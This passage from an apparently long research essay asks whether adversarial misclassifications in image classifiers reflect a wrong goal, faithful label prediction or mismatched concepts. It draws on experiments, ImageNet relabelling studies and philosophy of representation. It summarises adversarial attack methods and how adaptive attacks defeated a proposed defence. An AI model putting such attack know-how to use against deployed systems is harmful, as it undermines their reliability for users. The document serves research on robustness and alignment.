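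Two proposals in the comments would make the distinction measurable. The first is to infer a reward function from a system's behaviour in the new situation, train a new system on that function, and count the training steps the new system needs to perform as well as the original. For a classifier, this is close to copying its answers, because its behaviour consists only of labels. The second is to test whether fine-tuning or prompting removes the failure, much as in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability.

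### Faces with words on them

A useful comparison with the panda is a benchmark for image classifiers in which both candidate targets are easy to name. It uses photos of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled training pictures, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every other face the word "SAD". When shown a smiling face with the word "SAD", a classifier that has learned to read the words will answer "sad", while one that has learned to recognise expressions will answer "happy".

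Either answer could be the mistake, depending on whether the designers wanted to detect emotions or read text. Both rules fit the labelled pictures perfectly, so those pictures cannot show which rule was intended. The benchmark therefore requires an algorithm that produces both classifiers, with the help of unlabelled pictures in which some of the words and faces disagree. Its score is an average over all four combinations of word and expression, and mostly random behaviour can reach 75%. Once both classifiers exist, a person can choose between them by labelling a single mismatched picture.

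If the designers wanted the classifier to recognize facial expressions and it reads words written on the pictures instead, it is natural to conclude that it has the wrong goal. This is because it still reads competently, its target can be described in two words, and anyone can make a test picture with a pen. If it answers "sad" to one smiling face with "SAD" written on it, we can also predict its answers to other pictures of this kind.

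The altered dog photo resembles this case in one respect, because ordinary photos leave open whether a network should go by the animal or by the fine patterns that accompany it, just as the labelled faces leave open whether it should go by the smile or the word. A person could settle the matter by saying that the altered photo still shows a dog. Adversarial training in effect supplies this answer in advance for every small change, and Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that it moves the network's categories towards human ones.

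The two cases differ in how easily a person can identify the alternative target. A person can see the word "SAD" and knows how a classifier that reads the word would label a new picture. But researchers have to compute a fragile cat pattern from a network to find out what it looks like, and another network may respond to it only weakly.

### Intended features that networks learn but underuse

Shah and colleagues' remaining condition is that the system could have done what its designers wanted. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested something close to this for networks misled by visible cues such as backgrounds. They trained a network in the standard way, then discarded its last layer, which turns the network's features into a label. They kept the other layers frozen and trained a new last layer on a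 small set of pictures in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photos of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird. In another, CelebA, the task is to say whether celebrities in photos have blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of those pictures. The table gives the average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination of label and cue is in training, and the accuracy on the combination where the network did worst.

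| Dataset | Last layer | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds | Retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Original | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| CelebA | Retrained | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The researchers did not change the frozen part of the network, so it must already have contained good information about birds and hair. In a more direct test on Waterbirds, a network trained entirely on pictures with matching backgrounds scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but about 94% on the same kind of birds against plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight. Pretraining on ImageNet may have helped these networks, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without it.

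The researchers could not always fully recover the intended feature. In an artificial dataset, each picture had an easily recognised digit in its top half and a car or truck below. When the digit always agreed with the label, they could not reliably recover the vehicle type from the network's features. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures raised its shape bias, the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape, from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. So the intended feature was present to some extent, but a new last layer could not make full use of it.

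Experiments by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suggest that the method works because of the balance of the retraining pictures, and not, as they first suspected, because the new layer learns from pictures the rest of the network has not seen. Retraining brought no improvement when the misleading combinations were as common in the retraining pictures as in the original training set. A network can therefore contain the intended feature and still need new information about which feature to use. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images as well and concluded that the retrained networks remain susceptible to misleading cues.

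These results support the wrong-goal reading quite well for backgrounds. Quick tuning brings out the network's ability to recognise the bird, so most of the errors aren't due to inability. But the original Waterbirds network was right on about three-quarters of the pictures in its worst combination of bird and background. A network that detected only the background would have got nearly all of those wrong, so "detect the background" describes only part of what this network does.

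### Intended features under attack

The rebuilt pictures in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* indicate that standard networks also share many features with robust ones. If a standard network's only problem were giving these features too little weight, a new last layer should make it robust, much as one corrected the reliance on backgrounds.

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided several standard networks into six blocks of layers, reset some of the blocks, and trained those adversarially while keeping the others fixed. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the late blocks did not make the networks robust, but retraining the early ones did. On ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered too. They trained the reset blocks for 300 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, so even the retraining that worked was hardly quick tuning.

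Work on robust networks supports the same conclusion, with one complication. *Adversarially robust transfer learning (2019)* reports that robust networks stayed robust when researchers retrained only the final layers on ordinary photos, but lost robustness when they retrained more of the network. This suggests that robustness depends mainly on the features and only slightly on how the last layer weighs them. But in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs (2022)*, retraining the last layer of robust networks on ordinary photos improved ordinary accuracy and sharply reduced robustness. Those networks apparently still contained fragile predictive features, and the new layer gave them more weight. Changing the last layer's weights can therefore make a robust network fragile, but it has not been enough to make a standard network robust.

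Yet an attacked network can retain information about the dog. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attached a linear probe to each layer of a 152-layer ResNet. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's internal values. They attacked the network's final answer on CIFAR-10 pictures with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly except in the very last layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only there. When the final answer was "car", for example, the probes on the middle layers still gave "dog".

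The middle layers seemed reliable because the attack was aimed only at the network's final answer. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a probe in the middle of the network instead, that probe's accuracy fell to zero, while probes much earlier or later were less affected. The original attack therefore doesn't establish that the network recognises the dog but reports a car.

The researchers then tried to use the surviving information by combining the predictions of several layers and showing the network each picture at several resolutions. This defence seemed to work well under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it with attacks adapted to its random changes and its way of combining predictions. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 62% to 11%. So this method does not extract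 a representation of "dog" from the network's layers that an attacker cannot destroy.

This also explains why Siddiqui and Breuel could attribute the vulnerability to early layers even though probes on those layers still work. When they retrained the late blocks, the attack changed too and could again use the fragile features from the fixed early blocks. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers (2025)* describes a similar pattern in another kind of network. Neutralising an attack's effects only in the last layers left accuracy near zero, while neutralising them only in the first layer restored most of the accuracy.

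Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the internal values that ordinary and attacked pictures produce. In two-dimensional plots of a ResNet-50's late layers, the two groups hardly overlapped, so an attacked picture of a dog does not put the network into the same state as a picture of a real cat. This counts against the simplest wrong-goal explanation, that the network detects exactly the same features in the altered photo as in photos of cats. But such plots can exaggerate separation, and the two states could still share the pattern that leads to the answer "cat".

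Whether the network has the ability that Shah and colleagues require therefore depends on the setting. For a fixed set of altered photos, a probe on a middle layer can often still identify the animal, so the network arguably has the ability but doesn't use it in its final answer. Against an attacker who adapts to each repair, neither new late layers nor a combination of existing ones was enough. In that case, the error looks more like a missing ability than a competently pursued wrong goal.

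## Is the classifier faithfully predicting labels?

An ordinary classifier is trained to predict labels. If it is doing that faithfully, the altered dog photo shows only that some surprising patterns predict them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a classifier trained solely for accuracy tends to use "any available signal". A tail or ears are no more natural to it than any other equally predictive pattern.

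*Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares training to writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, gradient descent was "too smart", because it found patterns that do predict the labels. The fault would then lie with the people who wrote tests that could be passed without the behaviour they wanted. Gradient descent would have been "too dumb" if adversarial examples were instead like the bugs a hastily written program has wherever the tests don't reach.

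The essay also gives evidence for the "too dumb" explanation. On the concentric spheres, a network classified almost every point correctly, although most axes of its boundary were wrong. A person would need far fewer than a million points to notice that each one lies exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. The network's errors came from failing to learn this simple rule.

Transfer seems to favour "too smart", because hastily written programs would be unlikely to share a bug. One commenter on the essay doubted this, because people solving the same programming puzzle often make the same mistake. The objection is fair, and transfer alone shows only that the networks have something in common. The relabelling experiments are better evidence because the patterns the networks shared also classified ordinary photos.

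### Three meanings of "target"

Whether the classifier is faithful depends on what we take its target to be. The target could be low loss on the training sample, accuracy on the training distribution, or agreement with people on every possible image.

If the classifier's target is low loss on the training sample, answering "cat" for the altered dog does not raise that loss, since the photo is not in the sample. But hardly anyone would accept this as the whole target. Nakkiran's network for black and white squares met it almost perfectly by memorising wrong labels, and became fragile in the process.

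Engineers use a test set to estimate accuracy on the training distribution. The altered photo almost never appears in that distribution, so misclassifying it again barely lowers accuracy. The error can have two different causes. The network may rely on a pattern that improves its accuracy on ordinary photos but misleads it on the altered one. Or the sensitivity may not help with ordinary photos, and no test exposes it. I would call only the first case faithful label prediction, because the second is an untested defect.

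If the target is agreement with people on any image, the error is a plain failure, since people still see a dog.

Two observations by Tsipras and colleagues suggest that much of the fragility comes from relying on features that help predict the label. When they had few training examples, adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary images, most clearly on MNIST. With the full training sets, it lowered accuracy. We would expect this if fragility comes largely from accidents of the sample when data are scarce, and more from real regularities when data are plentiful. They also trained simple linear classifiers on MNIST using only the pixels that correlate relatively well with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training. As the researchers added pixels with weaker correlations, ordinary accuracy rose and robustness fell.

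### What an ideal predictor would answer

For the artificial images with 10,000 weak pixels, we can calculate what a perfect label predictor would do. This predictor, the Bayes-optimal classifier, uses the exact training distribution to give the most probable label for each image. Each image also has one visible feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time. Given the label, the visible feature and the pixels vary independently, so the predictor can add their evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable one label is than the other.

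For a pixel with value $x_i$, the log-odds in favour of the label +1 are

$$\log\frac{p(x_i\mid y=+1)}{p(x_i\mid y=-1)}=\frac{(x_i+0.03)^2-(x_i-0.03)^2}{2}=0.06\,x_i$$

On a typical image labeled +1, the pixel values add up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, so they contribute 0.06 × 300 = 18 to the log-odds. The visible feature, if it is right, contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The total of 20.9 corresponds to odds of roughly a billion to one for the correct label.

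An attacker lowers every weak pixel by 0.06 and leaves the visible feature unchanged. The pixel values now add up to −300 and contribute −18, which brings the total to −15.1. The ideal predictor then gives odds of about 3.5 million to one for the wrong label. The pixels' contribution varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 6, so the predictor is still right on about 0.6% of attacked images, compared with about 99.95% of ordinary ones.

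It makes sense for the predictor to give the pixels more weight than the visible feature. On ordinary images, the visible feature gives the wrong label 5% of the time, while the pixels taken together do so only about 0.13% of the time. When the two disagree, the pixels give the right label in about 97.5% of cases. For the visible feature to outweigh the pixels on a typical attacked image, its error rate would have to be below one in 66 million.

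This partly answers the objection, in another comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, that networks give confident answers even when fine detail and overall shape point to different classes. In this example, an ideal predictor also gives a confident answer. But that confidence depends on the pixels being independent, which they aren't in real photos. If the 10,000 pixels were 100 groups of 100 identical copies, they would contribute only 0.18 instead of 18, and the ideal predictor's answer would match the visible feature even after the attack. A network that counted every copy as separate evidence would be only about 63% accurate on ordinary images, so training would correct an error that large, but it might leave a subtler one. Nobody knows the distribution of real photos well enough to repeat the calculation for the dog, so we can't say whether an ideal predictor would label it a cat.

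### If the predictor allows for attacks

The calculation assumes that nobody tampers with the images. Suppose instead that an attacker alters a fraction *q* of them in this way and the predictor knows it. When the visible feature says one thing and the pixels another, there are two likely explanations. Either the image is ordinary and the visible feature is wrong, or someone has attacked the image and the visible feature is right. Ignoring the rare images whose pixels mislead by chance, the odds in favour of the visible feature are

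$$\frac{0.95\,q}{0.05\,(1-q)}=\frac{19\,q}{1-q}$$

If the attacker alters 1% of images, the predictor assigns a probability of 16% to the answer the visible feature indicates. At 5% the two explanations are equally likely, and at 10% that probability rises to 68%. The predictor should therefore change its answer once attacks are more common than the visible feature's errors, even though the image is the same.

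If nearly every image were attacked in this fixed way, the predictor could reverse how it interprets the pixels. Adversarial training rules that out because the attacker responds to the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak pixels are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04, a linear classifier trained against such an attacker relies on the visible feature and is right 95% of the time on both ordinary and attacked images. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) likewise points out that the best classifier against an adversary may differ considerably from the Bayes-optimal one.

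Standard training in effect sets *q* to zero. If the altered dog is like these artificial images, the network errs by applying a sound rule to a photo from a source its training didn't include.

### Where the reading does not fit

Some of a classifier's sensitivities, such as those that Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations exploit, do not help it predict labels. An ideal predictor would ignore a pattern that carries no information about the label, so label prediction cannot fully explain the classifier's sensitivities.

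A harder problem is that the training distribution may not determine the right label for an altered photo. In the artificial example it does, because the shifted pixels look just like those of an ordinary image from the other class. But suppose the attacker also changed the visible feature, which is always exactly 1 or −1, to 0.94. An image with that value has probability zero, so the distribution doesn't define even a probable label for it, and any answer would be as faithful as any other.

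*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, makes the general point. It assumes that every meaningful image has a true label, and it calls an altered image adversarial if the classifier gets the altered image's own true label wrong. If the training distribution covers all possible inputs, a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples in this sense. If the distribution leaves gaps, the classifier can have them in the gaps, where nothing constrains its answers. (The 10,000-pixel example does not contradict this, since there the attacked image keeps its original label whatever its pixels come to look like.)

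Altered photos probably fall in such gaps more often than the artificial images do. Siddiqui and Breuel found that adversarially altered photos put a network's late layers into states that hardly overlap with those for ordinary photos. If so, the data alone do not determine the answer "cat", which also depends on how this kind of network extends what it has learned to unfamiliar inputs. Two classifiers could agree on every ordinary photo but disagree about the altered dog, and accuracy on the training distribution would give no reason to prefer either.

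### When the labels themselves are off

One can also test this interpretation without perturbing images. If a classifier predicts a dataset's labels, its outputs should follow those labels even where the labels differ from what the designers wanted.

ImageNet has many such cases because of how its creators labelled it. They searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked paid workers whether each picture contained an object of that class. The workers did not know what the other classes were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked people to choose among several plausible labels for 10,000 of the photos. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 photos, and in 650 of these most people picked a main object other than the labelled one.

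Networks still predicted the official label of such photos much more often than they would have by naming one of the objects at random. Photos labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform. The researchers suggest that networks learn that uniforms are common in "pickelhaube" photos, while the helmets are uncommon in photos labelled "military uniform". This pattern is useful for predicting ImageNet labels but is a poor guide to what a picture mainly shows.

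Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues measured the effect by class in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They collected new labels for the validation photos, allowing several per photo, and imagined an oracle that knows all the correct labels and picks one at random. For photos labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. The networks must have learned something about which photos the labelling process tends to label "desktop computer".

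But the same networks do not copy every mistake in the labels. Judged by the new labels, the official ones are right for 90.02% of photos, while the two best single networks are right for about 90.5%. This is compatible with faithful label prediction, because a network that gives the most probable label for each photo will average out random mistakes and repeat systematic ones. Training for too long can weaken this averaging. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy on the official labels hardly changed (76.0% and 75.9%), but its accuracy on the new ones fell from 82.5% to 81.6%.

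A more recent relabelling lets us compare networks trained on ImageNet's labels with general models that answer questions about images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the validation photos of 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals because they are hard for non-experts. In 2,972 photos they found at least one ImageNet class, but not the one on the official label. The table shows four models' answers for these photos. Its middle column is the photos a model got right by the official labels minus those it got right by both sets of labels.

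| Model | Gave the rejected official label | Gave a label the annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet labels | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, general model | 38% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5, general model | 29% | 40% |

The classifiers trained on ImageNet gave the rejected label about twice as often as an accepted one. They had not trained on these photos, so they must have learned the labelling habits from other photos. I think this is the clearest evidence that such classifiers follow the dataset's labels where those labels differ from human judgement. The annotators could see several models' suggestions and made some mistakes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

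Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, extended the work to all 50,000 validation photos. They judged about 12% of the official labels incorrect and found no ImageNet class in 3.8% of the photos. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02's only from 91.33% to 91.38%. EVA-02 was still the most accurate model tested, so for most photos predicting the label and naming the object give the same answer.

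Some classes no longer match the designers' definitions. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which a "sunglass" is a lens for starting fires. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out that the photos in this class show sunglasses, which already had their own class. A "tiger cat" should be a striped domestic cat, but when the researchers ran another model on the training photos of that class, it identified 23.8% of them as tigers. A classifier that calls a tiger a "tiger cat" may therefore be predicting the label faithfully. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), which reviewed ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists, found that 11.5% were unclearly defined and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

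These examples don't directly explain the altered dog, because the original photo is labeled correctly and people can see military uniforms and monitors. Label errors show that a classifier will learn to predict the labels even where they differ from the intended categories. The evidence that it uses fragile patterns to do so comes from the perturbation experiments.

Agreement with people is also hard to define, because people often disagree with each other about a photo's label. Several earlier studies had checked 57.2% of the validation photos more than once, but all the checkers agreed on only 33% of the full set. Labels are even less reliable in collections of photos chosen because models fail on them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the pictures in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label, so many apparent failures there may be correct answers.

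## Is the classifier using concepts unlike ours for the right target?

On the concept-mismatch reading, the classifier sorts pictures by the animal they show, as its designers wanted, but its category "dog" covers a different set of images from ours. It includes almost all ordinary photos of dogs but leaves out some that differ only by a faint pattern. A birdwatcher makes a comparable mistake when she takes a wooden decoy for a duck. She is looking for ducks, but the outline and colours she goes by also fit the decoy.

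### Green, grue and the altered dog

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects adversarial examples with an older puzzle about which categories we should trust. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why the emeralds we have examined support the claim that all emeralds are green. If we define "grue" as green before some future time *t* or blue after it, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. The same evidence therefore seems to support the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that emeralds will be blue after *t*.

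Whether "grue" or "green" seems artificial depends on which words we start with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a time, but if "bleen" means blue before *t* or green after it, then "green" means grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would therefore find "green" artificial. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that people have long used it. W. V. Quine replied that this habit comes from evolution, which shaped human perception to notice features that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust those features.

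A classifier's training photos are similarly consistent with more than one category. They fit "dog", but if a certain faint pattern practically never appears on a dog, they fit "dog, unless that pattern is present" just as well. The second category seems absurd to people because of their evolutionary history, which a network does not share.

Buckner does not conclude that the network's categories are bad. Quine expected scientists in mature fields to replace the inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories predict best. Some features that people cannot grasp may also be real. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display works. If non-robust features are like these colours, the network detects something about cats that people miss, even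 though it misclassifies the altered dog.

### Lens flare

Researchers had mostly argued about whether the patterns behind adversarial examples are signal or noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, that they are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, we can use lens flare in a photo to work out roughly where the light source was, but the flare's shape and colours depend as much on the lens as on the light.

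Buckner also gives an example from his own perception. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route set off visual migraines, and this happened nowhere else. The jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not a feature of the forest.

An artefact can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another, as Fourier series show. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but does not remove it. In the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the argument, Buckner applies this to heart recordings. The overshoot could help someone locate the phases of a heartbeat, but someone who used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage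 could make a serious mistake.

Buckner proposes several ways to tell artefacts from real but inscrutable features. One is to classify non-robust features by type and find out which network designs produce each type. He starts from Goh's distinction between sums of many weak patterns and mixtures of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixtures resemble "grue" because they join unrelated things, and they can be replaced with their useful part without loss. The sums may be worth keeping. (Buckner describes the sums as robust, but in Goh's account they are useful and non-robust.) The patterns that D_det transmits cannot be mere mixtures, so they are candidates for real features on this test.

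This classification has a weakness because it equates "robust" with "understandable to people". On MNIST, some features resist large perturbations even though people would not use them to define a digit. Conversely, averaged perturbations can show outlines that people recognise.

Buckner takes another proposal, triangulation, from sociology. If several very different methods find the same feature in the same data, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The patterns behind the dog-cat error do well on this test if we vary the architecture but keep training with labels, and poorly in Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods. Whether they pass therefore depends on which differences between methods matter, and Buckner warns that we may not know this in advance.

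The earlier paper also suggests causal intervention. Treating Buckner's migraine would not change the forest, which confirms that the jagged shapes were not part of it. With photos, one has to intervene on the scene, because editing a faint pattern or the ears in a picture never changes the animal. A researcher could photograph the same cats before and after clipping their fur, and then with a different camera. The pattern would be a mark of cats if it changed with the fur, but an artefact of how people took the photos if it changed only with the camera.

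In the journal version, Buckner replaces this test with a broader standard. The virtues of an explanation include precision, factual accuracy and insensitivity to background conditions, as well as being easy for people to understand. A feature that people can't understand might compensate by doing well on the other virtues. Non-robust features can do well on accuracy, but almost by definition they do badly on insensitivity to background conditions.

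The comparison with lens flare only partly fits the dog-cat error. A lens creates the flare, but a network only selects patterns that already predict the label in the photos. "Artefact" therefore describes the network's fragility better than it describes the patterns.

Buckner also suggests that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts, because someone generated it artificially. This is plausible for pictures that look like television static, but less plausible for the altered dog photo, which began as a photograph of a real dog.

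*Humans can decipher adversarial images* offers a more charitable idea, which he also discusses. Networks may model how things look to people quite well, but nobody trained them to distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, while a classifier has to answer "dog". This may explain some errors on strange images, but it explains the altered photo less well, because that photo doesn't look like a cat to people.

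### What would make the category about dogs?

The concept-mismatch reading assumes that the classifier's category is about dogs. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, its visual system enters a certain state and the frog snaps. The thing is usually a fly, but an airgun pellet can have the same effect. The frog was wrong about the pellet if the state represents flies, but right if it represents small, dark, moving things.

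On the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's state would mean "fly or pellet", since both cause it, and could never be wrong. Likewise, the classifier's "cat" state would mean "cat or suitably altered dog", and no adversarial example could fool it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, in connection with neural networks. The paper also points out that a dog affects a network through a chain of causes, including the pattern of light it reflects. It is unclear why the network's state should represent the dog and not the light.

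Teleosemantic theories try to solve this by tying what a state represents to its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating flies and fail to do so when a pellet goes past.

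Selection alone does not determine what the frog's state represents, because the flies that fed its ancestors were also small, dark and moving. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Karen Neander's theory that such states represent small, dark, moving objects because their function is to respond to those features. The paper also argues that training is a form of selection, so teleosemantics can apply to artificial networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also draws on teleosemantics for AI systems, but notes that some philosophers doubt whether behaviour and history are enough to determine exactly what a state represents.

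The doubt about the target is justified for image classifiers. Training strengthened the "cat" state because it helped lower the loss on labelled photos. In those photos, cats, the label "cat" and certain fine patterns mostly occurred together, so the training history is consistent with at least these three targets.

| What the "cat" state represents | Is "cat" a mistake for the altered dog? | Reading it supports |
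|---|---|---|
| Cats | Yes | Concept mismatch |
| Photos that people label "cat" | Yes, but a reasonable one given the training photos | Label prediction |
| Fine patterns common in photos of cats | No | Wrong goal |

Any theory that relies on history faces a further objection. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained classifier. The two networks would give the same answers to every photo, but only the trained one would have a history that could make its states represent cats. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses a similar case, "Swampman", a person-like creature without an evolutionary history, and asks whether a representation needs the right origin or can also get its content from design, learning or its role in a larger system.

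We can also try to determine a state's content from its role inside the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that has to detect whether two inputs are the same. Suppose two different inputs put it into the state it normally enters for identical ones, and it then outputs the wrong label. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the inputs as the same. But a more complicated description that includes this odd pair would fit the network perfectly, so by the paper's strict standard the network implements that description and not the simple one, on which it detects sameness.

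For the classifier, the complicated description would be "cat, or dog with one of these patterns", a category as contrived as "grue". To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler description that fits its behavior slightly less well.

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, examines the philosopher Frances Egan's more radical view that a system really represents only the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function it computes. On this view, a classifier's inputs are lists of numbers, its outputs are labels, and talk about dogs is a convenient gloss. Facchin replies that even the mathematical content is ambiguous. A device that adds the numbers from 1 to 9 could equally well be combining US presidents. When we say it adds 7 and 9 to get 16, we could also say it takes Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, and returns Lincoln, the sixteenth.

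Facchin also argues that we cannot explain adversarial misclassifications satisfactorily without appealing to content about the world. This seems right, because the network computes its function just as correctly for the altered dog as for any other photo, and the answer "cat" is an error only because the output is supposed to stand for an animal. However, the people who wrote the label list decided what the outputs stand for, and their decision does not determine what the network's internal states represent.

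Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the indeterminacy problem. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing theories fail to solve it, and proposes a new version of teleosemantics. Bergman suggests in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy, just as we accept that words such as "bald" have no exact boundary. If classifiers have this kind of indeterminacy, there may be no fact about which row of the table is correct, however much we learn about the network.

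### Can training remove the mismatch?

The mismatch would matter less if better training could remove it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the network's category as a "squiggly alien set" and quotes a 2018 exchange on this question between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, meaning inputs that seem typical of the training data but get an answer the designers did not intend. He thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He also doubted that, by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find.

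Christiano considered the problem mainly a matter of network size. A network has to be larger, and needs more data, to classify all perturbed photos correctly than to classify most ordinary photos correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data. He also argued that an AI system can be safe even if its learned boundary differs from the intended one in harmless ways, as long as it avoids catastrophic mistakes by a wide margin.

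Some evidence supports Christiano. Mądry and colleagues' larger networks learned something useful from adversarial training, though the smallest did not. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes their attack with a large L2 budget on a robust MNIST network. Many of the changes made sense to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle-left part of an 8 to make a 3. The essay cites this and Gaziv and colleagues' results as signs that removing the squiggles may be feasible, though it notes that some meaningless specks remained in the altered digits.

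Yudkowsky has been right about the timing so far, since several companies are trying to build general AI while attackers can still fool current models such as Qwen3-VL. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of what it would take to match people on CIFAR-10 is also discouraging, since it covers only one kind of small change to very small pictures. But the estimate assumes current methods, so it does not show that the squiggles are impossible to remove.

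A commenter on the essay suggested that some categories may have no smooth boundary to learn. For example, a tiny change to a business plan might decide whether the business succeeds. The essay's author replied that a function from plans to profits still exists, and that the difficulty lies in the tools used to approximate it. The objection has little force for dogs, because people's answers about whether an image shows a dog hardly change under small perturbations, so a more robust boundary than the network's exists.

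Larger models have a shape bias closer to that of people. According to another comment, ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, has a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. Both networks in Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison were below 50%. One commenter suspected that the improvement came partly from researchers targeting this benchmark, as well as from scale. A higher shape bias doesn't imply robustness, and another commenter expected such models to still have adversarial examples, but ones that look less strange to us.

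### Typical faces and the most cat-like picture

Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has argued that learned models capture complicated categories better than many people feared. An older argument held that human values are too complex to write down, and that leaving out even one of them could be disastrous. Grace compares this to a programmer describing a face by hand, who might forget the nostrils, whereas image generators produce realistic faces with such details included. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that language models put English adjectives in the usual order although nobody programmed the rule. By the same reasoning, a model that can draw convincing dogs has probably learned most of what people mean by "dog".

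Critics reply that these generators produce typical faces, which is easier than judging every possible picture correctly. A classifier can give its highest scores to pictures that are nothing like typical ones. One proposed test is to find the picture a classifier rates as most cat-like and see whether people recognise a cat. If they do, exposing the mismatch may take a deliberate attack, but if they don't, any strong search for high scores could expose it.

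Standard networks mostly fail this test. Adjusting a picture to maximize one of their outputs tends to produce noise and fine repeating patterns. Salvatore and colleagues' experiments suggest the same, although they did not look for the highest score. The highest score is also hard to interpret, because a network can give a probability of nearly 100% to an enormous number of pictures.

This result does not refute Grace. A classifier can also steer an image generator towards cats while a separate model keeps the picture realistic, and the results look like cats. A system can thus draw on good knowledge of typical cats even if the classifier's boundary is unreliable far from them. The test does show that a standard classifier's score is a poor thing to maximise without such a restraint.

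The mismatch might also come from the training data. Labelled photos contain much less information than people get by touching things, moving around them and watching what happens. A network trained on richer experience might form more human-like categories. So far, adding text has not been enough, since CLIP also accepted noise in Salvatore and colleagues' tests. Agreement on ordinary photos would not prove that the categories had converged, because today's classifiers already agree with people on most of those.

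### When a different concept amounts to a wrong goal

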